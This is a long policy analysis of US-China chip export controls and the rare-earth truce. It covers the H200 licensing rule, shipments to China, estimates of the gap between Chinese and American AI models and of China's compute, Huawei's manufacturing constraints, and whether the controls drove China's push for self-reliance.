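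A Japanese magnet that sells for $50 and contains $2 of Chinese dysprosium is 4 percent Chinese by value. That is far below the usual American threshold but forty times the Chinese threshold of 0.1 percent, so the Japanese manufacturer would have needed Beijing's permission to sell the magnet to a German or American customer. China said it would generally refuse permission for sales to foreign militaries.

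China probably copied the American method because it faced the same difficulty. A control that applies only at the border does not cover a metal once it has gone into a magnet made in Japan and then into an American weapon. After China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, Reuters found that antimony kept arriving through Thailand and Mexico. China's export control law of 2020 and regulations of 2024 already gave officials a basis for applying controls abroad. The timing suggests that Beijing also wanted a measure it could offer to withdraw, since it announced controls of similar reach ten days after the affiliates rule.

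China's rare earth export controls were so broad that they made trouble for every country that uses rare earths. News Ghana's *China Suspends Rare Earth Export Controls After Trump Xi Summit* suggests that China may have miscalculated by confronting the whole world instead of the United States alone. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.

### The truce and its extension

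Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States did the same with the affiliates rule, which had been in force for six weeks. Trump also halved the 20 percent tariff he had imposed over the fentanyl trade, which lowered the overall American tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 percent, according to News Ghana.

China kept the licensing system it had created in April, as Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) reported. It promised to issue general licences, which let exporters ship to approved kinds of customers without applying each time. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, these would cover rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite for American users and their suppliers. Because China kept the licence requirement,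 it can slow shipments again without announcing anything.

On 24 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of both sides' suspensions, which were due to lapse in November. Both governments put the extension into effect on 9 November.

| Measure | Took effect or announced | First suspension ended | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
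| Chinese rare-earth controls of October | 9 October 2025 | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | December 2024 | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

BIS has not changed the text of the affiliates rule, so the rule will take effect again automatically after 10 January 2027 unless the agency acts, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). In its notice, BIS gave no reason for the new date beyond the need to prolong the suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects the extension to the exchange for rare earths.

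American officials were not satisfied with how China was carrying out the deal. A week before the extension took effect, Bessent urged China's vice premier to carry out the Busan commitments "fully and immediately", and the US trade representative mentioned critical minerals in particular. A former senior official told The National that some in the government thought China had "overpromised and underdelivered".

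The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Commerce announced its restrictions on remote access to AI chips. China's commerce ministry said the restrictions broke the understandings the leaders had reached and threatened countermeasures, but on 24 November it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes that China makes 99 percent of the world's primary gallium.

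The Shenzhen meeting settled very little about chips. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account mentioned them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The leaders agreed to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations and to cooperate more on AI and drug control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that they announced no start date for a planned tariff cut on $30 billion of each other's goods. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi would set "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Bessent added that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

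Trump may have less to offer at the next deadline. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the party was signalling a push for strict controls on high-end chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The H200 rule

In December 2025, five weeks after Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that 25 percent of the sales would go to the United States. BIS wrote this into its regulations with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial.

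A chip qualifies under the rule if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800, is well below both limits, and AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just qualifies. Nvidia's Blackwell chips exceed the limits. The old thresholds still decide whether a chip needs a licence, so chips above them but within the new limits can be sold only with a licence and under conditions.

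BIS also limited the more lenient review to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, or sold one to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume denial. To qualify for the lenient review, chips from Taiwan have to pass through the United States, where the government can have them tested and collect a tariff.

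An applicant must certify that exports will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users. It must also show that its sales to China stay within a cap:

computing power of the product exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% × computing power of the same product shipped to US customers for use in the US

Both sides of the formula use total TPP, and every unit of a product has the same TPP, so in practice the cap is one chip for China for every two in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 1,000,000 H200s to American users, it could send 500,000 to China. AMD's chip has a separate cap based on AMD's own American sales. A chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have no allowance.

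The cap is looser than it sounds because it counts all American shipments since the product went on sale. American customers bought many H200s in 2024 and 2025 before moving on to Blackwell. Those purchases still count, so Nvidia could send China far more H200s in one year than American customers bought that year.

An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must check each shipment there, and can do so by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. This check doesn't cover where the chips go afterwards, so for that BIS relies on the buyer's own procedures. The exporter must describe how the buyer screens its customers, list remote users connected with China, Russia and six other places, and confirm that no military user or Entity List company will have access. If the buyer rents out the chips, it may not pass on models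 trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

Chinese companies had a chance to comment on these conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Commerce shared its proposals with Nvidia in early 2026, and Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others. The lawyer then explained the Chinese companies' position to American agencies on a call. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that it is not clear whether Commerce adopted any of their changes. Regulators often consult the companies that must carry out a rule, but this consultation included the buyers that the safeguards were meant to restrain.

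A separate presidential proclamation on 14 January imposed the tariff, which charges 25 percent on imported chips in two narrow performance bands. The first band, which includes the H200, covers a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500 with memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers a TPP of 20,800 to 21,100 with bandwidth of 5,800 to 6,200 (Mondaq, 2026). Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that will be re-exported. The importer of an H200 worth $30,000 would owe $7,500. By taxing chips on import, the government avoided the constitutional ban on export taxes, which had cast doubt on the 15 percent arrangement.

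### What reached Chinese buyers

Washington approved many more chips than China let in. On the day BIS released the rule, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that the White House adviser David Sacks had described China as "rejecting" the H200. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One source said that Chinese firms had pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

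The House committee later published the licensing totals, which count chips approved rather than delivered. BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications by 11 May, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had requested. WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, all companies that the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

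In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August, after Beijing began granting import permits case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

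In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. The story, carried by CNA as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, also cites an earlier report that China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200 to train models and Chinese processors to run them.

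Nvidia's accounts fit the smaller numbers better. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, it sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia did not say how much of this came from the H200 (Financial Express, 2026). At an assumed $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 chips, less than a sixth of the reported stockpile of 600,000. Some of the Hong Kong chips may have reached distributors through sales that Nvidia recorded elsewhere, or their owners may not have paid for them yet. The stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people, so it is less certain than the sales total.

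On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" these products to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier, during a board investigation of his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, which American officials were investigating over smuggling. Bessent said on 20 November that he did not expect the policy on the H200 to change, so the halt was Nvidia's decision and its licences remained. Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November with Trump's help, so the halt may not be permanent.

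### Dependence against scarcity

Huang was the most frequent advocate of selling chips to China. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler argued in a BIS press release (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

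One assumption behind allowing sales is that China will buy the chips. Its companies plainly want them. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow. But Beijing decides how much they may import, and it has twice held back purchases after Washington allowed them.

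The argument also depends on Chinese companies that use American chips becoming dependent on them for the long term. This is partly plausible, because engineers write their programs for Nvidia's software and moving them to another chip takes time. However, Beijing's instruction to train models on the H200 and run them on domestic processors would give Chinese chipmakers the larger and steadier part of the business, while American chips would do what Chinese chips cannot yet do. Repeated American policy reversals also encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. A company that lost access to the H20 overnight in April 2025 has a reason to keep a Chinese supplier even if the H200 is better.

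After Shenzhen, Trump said of the chips, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves." China has been trying to do that anyway since the 1990s. American sales would slow the effort only if they took customers from Chinese chipmakers, and they can't take many while Beijing rations imports and domestic firms can sell everything they make. Trump's argument would be stronger if Chinese factories could one day meet all the demand, because each foreign chip would then replace a Chinese one.

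Revenue is now a weaker reason to allow chip sales to China. China once provided 13 percent of Nvidia's sales, and Huang estimated the Chinese AI market at $50 billion for 2026. But Nvidia's licensed sales were $2.4 billion in one quarter, about 2 percent of its $115.8 billion in revenue. The company did not need those sales to pay for research.

Opponents argue from the premise that Chinese AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. The prices and the scale of smuggling support this premise. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. The H200 matches the H100 in calculating speed, so delivering all 879,868 approved H200s would have raised that total by nearly half. The estimate is rough, but the increase would be substantial even if China had started with far more chips.

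Opponents also argue that the army can end up using a chip sold to a company. A group of Democratic senators warned that the H200 could help China's military and its cyberattacks on the United States. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with deep military ties had bought H200s in October, although it was on an American blacklist. One such purchase is weak evidence of how many chips these buyers get, and a weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred could probably get them from smugglers. Denying China a million chips restrains large commercial developers far more reliably than small military users, so the stronger part of the opponents' case is about China's general progress in AI.

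Some opponents also object that selling chips to China leaves fewer for buyers elsewhere. The rule partly addresses this by protecting American orders and foundry capacity. It does not mention high-bandwidth memory, which the H200 also needs and which only three companies make in quantity.

Both sides can accept that old chips are less dangerous than new ones. Trump told reporters that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and suggested that sales of Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. This brings back the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022, under which China's access keeps improving while the gap stays about the same. That may be acceptable if the danger lies in China's position relative to the United States. It is harder to accept if the danger lies in what a given amount of computing lets China do, because a chip that can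 help design a missile can still do so after Nvidia releases a faster one.

### Whether a control can have a price

Critics of the revenue share and the tariff argue that a payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip sale safer, and that if the sale is safe, the government has no security reason to restrict it and is using a security law to raise money. Raising revenue is not among the purposes for which the Export Control Reform Act permits controls.

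The objection holds against the tariff but not against the other conditions on H200 sales. Many sales carry some risk and some benefit, and a regulator can reasonably allow them on conditions that make the benefit outweigh the risk. The H200's volume cap, user checks and ban on military use are each supposed to reduce the risk. A tariff could do so too if it made buyers purchase less. But Chinese buyers who will pay three times last year's price are unlikely to be put off by 25 percent, so the tariff adds revenue and hardly any protection.

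A payment also gives officials a reason to approve sales, since each H200 licence brings in money and the department that judges the risk answers to a president who advertised the revenue. Washington has asked the Dutch government to stop ASML from making profitable sales to China, and a Dutch minister can now ask why Dutch companies should give up those sales while the US Treasury takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from China.

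Trading a control for minerals is different from selling a licence, because American missile and aircraft makers need dysprosium and gallium. Suspending the affiliates rule to maintain those supplies may therefore have served security better than enforcing it. But BIS had adopted the rule because listed companies were buying through subsidiaries, and they can keep doing so under the truce. China has also learned that threatening mineral supplies can get an American control suspended within weeks. If Washington wants to restore the affiliates rule on 10 January, it will have to find other suppliers of refined rare earths, which Semafor expects to take years, or be ready to go without.

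## What the controls did to Chinese AI and chipmaking

American officials and their advisers have had several aims for the chip controls. BIS's 2022 rule was mainly meant to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military. Sullivan wanted as large a lead as possible, which in AI usually means slowing the development of the best Chinese models. Opponents of the H200 sales focus on the number of chips, and want the United States and its partners to hold as much of the world's compute as they can. The controls could achieve any one of these aims and fail at the others.

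The controls were partly aimed at China's military. Researchers at Georgetown University searched the Chinese army's public purchase records for part of 2020 and identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of them American designs. In January 2024 Reuters found tender documents showing that military bodies and state universities had since bought small batches of Nvidia chips that BIS had restricted. But these small purchases are not evidence that Alibaba can get the tens of thousands of chips it needs to train a leading model.

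A large lead in compute does not guarantee a long lead in models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for AI training as China, while the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If the compute behind leading models grows fourfold a year, as it roughly has recently, a 16-fold lead equals two years of growth (4 × 4 = 16). Chinese developers have closed much of that gap by other means. They can read published research and concentrate their chips on a few models. American companies also accuse them of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. Beijing rejects the accusation.

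Michael Horowitz argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the more important contest is over who adopts AI fastest and most widely. Chinese developers do well in that contest with cheap models that anyone can download, even if American models are better.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) was an average of four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

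"Not clearly better" is a generous test. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025. By the stricter test, Kimi was at least five months behind at release.

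This compares open models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Epoch AI also compared the two countries directly and found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to about the start of 2026. The gap ranged from four months to 14 and was largest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

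*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a much narrower set of skills, those used in hacking. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as American models from four months earlier. The institute also ran the models through simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the leading Chinese models seem to have gained ground on cyber tasks.

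That gain may not last. The institute warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026. In a joint British and American test, Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The best open model in October was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index, according to its *Open-weight models*.

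The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the choice of test. In April 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks chosen in advance. DeepSeek scored 96 percent on public problems from a high-school mathematics competition, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 46 percent against GPT-5.5's 79 on a non-public test of abstract reasoning. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind, whereas the company's own choice of benchmarks implied about two. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the controls, but its private tests are a strength because developers cannot train for questions they have not seen. *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight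 may describe much the same gap.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open model against best overall, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to about January 2026 | Best Chinese model against best American | 7 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Chinese open models against American closed ones, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
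| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, partly private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Best open model against best closed, cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026). A percentage like this depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch AI's index, where leading models score around 155, an eight-point gap is about 5 percent, yet it is roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

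None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls, because they don't show how good Chinese models would have been without them. There is no usable baseline from before the controls, since Epoch AI's index starts in January 2023, three months after the first chip rule. Chinese developers also trained on chips they had stockpiled, rented abroad or possibly smuggled, so the gap reflects controls that leaked and is weak evidence of what tighter ones would do. The narrowing since 2024 doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the gap might have closed faster without them.

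### How much compute China has

The controls act directly on compute, so chip counts are better evidence of their effect than model quality, though the counts are uncertain. The Institute for Progress estimated China's total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, with American-designed chips accounting for about 65 percent of the 2027 figure. The estimate includes Chinese production, legal imports, smuggled chips and about 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

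An earlier count was about 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checked that figure by estimating how much computing Chinese AI services need, and got 2.8 million. It cautions that its method involved a good deal of guesswork, so the close agreement may be luck.

Rented compute is the hardest part to count because cloud companies don't publish who uses their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound is an extreme case, but if it were right, China would have far more compute than either total, and the American lead would be much smaller than officials suppose. The controls' effect on compute is clearly much less certain than it appears from the published totals.

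American companies have far more AI compute than Chinese ones. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the AI compute it could track at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is close to the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply for all the chips in China, including smuggled ones.

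Chinese chipmakers look stronger when measured by market share. The research firm IDC counted 2 million AI accelerators shipped to customers in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). But IDC counts units regardless of how powerful each chip is.

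Huawei's chips are weak by current standards. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Its main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. A quarter as many chips at a seventh of the speed comes to about 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, which puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American production.

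The higher estimate puts Huawei's entire 2026 output at the equivalent of about 750,000 H100s, assuming every chip is an Ascend 950. BIS had already approved more H200-class chips than that for China by May. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that exporting 3 million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028.

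### Why Huawei cannot make more chips

Huawei needs processor dies, memory and packaging to build an accelerator, and whichever is scarcest sets the limit. Until 2020, it could order dies from TSMC. Now it relies mainly on SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has no extreme-ultraviolet machines. It has to print fine patterns in several passes on immersion machines, so it gets fewer working dies from each wafer, the disc of silicon on which a foundry prints chips. The proportion that work is the yield, and it enters the calculation like this:

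processors per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per processor

A wafer holds about 80 dies of the size Huawei has used in its Ascend chips. In early 2025, press reports put the yield for the Ascend 910C at about 40 percent, double that of a year earlier. Each processor uses two dies, so at that yield a wafer produces 16 processors. To make 1.5 million processors a year, Huawei would need about 94,000 wafers, or 7,800 a month.

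SMIC can probably supply that many. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei cannot use all of this capacity, because phone processors and other designers' AI chips are made on the same production lines, but the figures still suggest that dies are not the main limit.

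Memory is scarcer. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) has begun making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. High-bandwidth memory is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of eight layers had an 82 percent chance of surviving production, only about 20 percent of stacks would work (0.82⁸ = 0.20).

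Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if the company uses only Chinese memory. In 2028, Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, giving it roughly 100 times Huawei's output. Huawei's larger share this year suggests that it still depends heavily on foreign memory, some of it probably from the stockpiles it built before BIS restricted the trade in December 2024. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the entire domestic supply, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

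Better lithography would improve the dies themselves. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, with help from former ASML employees, had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine. It could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted it to make them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Somala and Bye also think that Chinese machines for the densest chips are unlikely before 2030. Until then, Huawei plans to use larger packages, simpler number formats and groups of up to 8,192 linked chips. These raise the total computing power it can offer, but they use more silicon and electricity than a denser chip would.

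The Council on Foreign Relations' analysis argues that Huawei's shortfall is evidence that the controls work. Huawei's history supports this. In 2020, TSMC made Huawei's flagship phone processor on a 5-nanometre process. Five years later, TechInsights took apart Huawei's newest phone processor and judged that SMIC's best process still fell short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. SMIC was already years behind TSMC before any of these controls, so they didn't create the whole gap, but they did force Huawei to move from TSMC to SMIC. That effect is far more direct than anything the model benchmarks can show.

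### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers have been complaining about the shortage of advanced chips for years. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its using less training compute than the leading closed models. A month later Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. He said that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

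When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it again acknowledged that its model was behind the best, by about three to six months. It also said that it lacked the chips to offer the larger version, V4 Pro, to most customers, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations collection.

The most recent company statements came after the restrictions on renting chips abroad. In November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's shortage could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba may lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), a summary of Reuters reporting.

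Companies have reason to exaggerate a chip shortage, both to get more chips and to excuse weaker models. But Tencent and Alibaba were telling their own investors bad news, which companies rarely invent. Lin's complaint is also specific and fits the other evidence, because a company that has to choose between serving customers and running experiments will release a good model and then struggle to develop the next one.

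### Efficiency and the value of a chip

DeepSeek is also the best-known example of a company working around the shortage. It trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, the chips with slower links that BIS had allowed into China for most of a year. Its engineers designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text, which reduced the calculations needed. They also set aside some of each chip's processing units to manage traffic between chips, which partly made up for the slow links. The final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

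Gains like these offset a chip shortage only while competitors lack them. Suppose a Chinese developer has 100,000 chips and an American one has 800,000 of the same kind, and the Chinese developer finds a method that gets three times as much work from each chip. The table gives each developer's capacity as the equivalent number of chips running the old method.

| | Chinese developer | American developer | American lead |
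|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 100,000 | 800,000 | 8 times |
| Only the Chinese developer has it | 300,000 | 800,000 | 2.7 times |
| Both have it | 300,000 | 2,400,000 | 8 times |
| Both have it, and the Chinese developer buys 100,000 more chips | 600,000 | 2,400,000 | 4 times |

DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can adopt them within months, but those companies keep many of their own methods secret. The last row shows why efficiency makes chips more valuable to a company that is short of them. With the new method, another 100,000 chips add 300,000 units of work instead of 100,000.

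More efficient models are also cheaper to use, so people use them more. Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day in March 2026, about 40 percent more than in the previous year, according to a Chinese official's figures in BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland review. If a new method cuts the computing for each answer by two-thirds but customers ask for four times as many answers, a company needs a third more chips. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers while it added servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

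Some of this engineering had causes other than American policy. In written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, Kyle Chan attributed the Chinese industry's interest in efficient models to its limited compute and capital and to Beijing's priorities, such as spreading AI through the economy. American laboratories with plenty of chips also work on efficiency because it saves them money.

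### What the controls cost American suppliers

The most careful study of American losses is a 2024 staff report by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three co-authors. They used supply-chain data to find American companies that were selling to Chinese firms when BIS restricted those firms, then compared the suppliers' share-price changes around each announcement with what market movements would predict. The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5 percent more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion.

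Affected suppliers' share prices fell, and the companies borrowed less from banks, earned less and employed fewer people afterwards. They also became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not restricted, perhaps because they feared those customers would be restricted next. The researchers found no sign that suppliers replaced the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

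The $130 billion figure comes from a study of restrictions on named companies, which work differently from the chip thresholds. It measures the losses investors expected in the days around the announcements, and expectations can be wrong. When BIS issued the October 2022 rules, for example, the toolmaker Applied Materials warned that they could cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales in the following year. By early 2024, more than 40 percent of its revenue came from China, because Chinese factories were buying as much equipment for older chips as they could. Nvidia grew enormously over the same years because of demand elsewhere. Both companies might have sold even more without the controls, but forecasts that the controls would leave American firms unable to pay for research have not come true so far.

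### Whether the controls caused China's self-reliance

Chinese policy before 2022 is strong evidence that China already wanted its own chip industry. This weakens the simple version of a common criticism, that the controls pushed China to build an industry it would otherwise have been content to do without.

| Year | Chinese policy |
|---|---|
| 2006 | National science plan includes major projects on chip design and chipmaking equipment |
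| 2014 | State chip investment fund, first phase, about 139 billion yuan |
| 2015 | *Made in China 2025* aims for 70 percent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025 |
| 2019 | Second phase of the fund, about 204 billion yuan |
| 2024 | Third phase of the fund, 344 billion yuan |

Beijing had set the goal of chip self-sufficiency and committed the equivalent of about $50 billion to it before the October 2022 rule, but the results had been disappointing. In 2021, factories in China made about 17 percent of the chips the country used, and Chinese-owned companies made less than 7 percent. Chinese phone makers and internet companies preferred foreign chips, which were better, and Chinese chip factories preferred foreign tools.

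If the controls changed those preferences, the toolmakers' sales should have grown faster afterward. Naura, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, increased its revenue by 49 percent in 2020, 60 percent in 2021, 52 percent in 2022, 50 percent in 2023 and 35 percent in 2024, so it was growing just as fast before the October rule as after it. The controls may still have increased demand, because Washington had already restricted ZTE and Huawei, and Naura's customers could have concluded in 2019 that they might be cut off too. Steady growth may also hide some extra demand, because sustaining 50 percent growth is harder for a large company than for a small one.

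The economists Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei used patent citations to measure how far Chinese and American technology had separated in each field. In fields where the two had separated, Chinese firms took out more patents but were less productive and less valued by investors. Separation seems to have prompted more inventive activity without making up for what the firms lost. The study shows only an association. Chinese firms have often received subsidies for patenting, so the extra patents may overstate the extra innovation.

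The controls have more clearly affected what Chinese companies plan to buy. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027, and after the November 2026 restrictions it was considering moving up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to Freedom Bunker. Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar plans, mostly using chips they designed themselves. None of the three had settled the amounts. The companies had budgeted for Nvidia until the rule came out, so American policy is clearly the cause. Chinese chips will not fully replace what the companies lost, because Chinese factories cannot meet the demand, and Tencent's total AI spending in 2027 may fall below this year's.

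Beijing has pushed for self-reliance even when Washington loosened its controls. It discouraged purchases of the H20 and held up imports of the H200 after American officials had approved both. In late 2025, according to Reuters, it also began requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. This suggests that American controls were not the main reason for self-reliance. They probably contributed mainly by giving private companies a commercial reason to do what the government had wanted for years. They also gave Chinese chipmakers demanding customers, which subsidies had failed to do.

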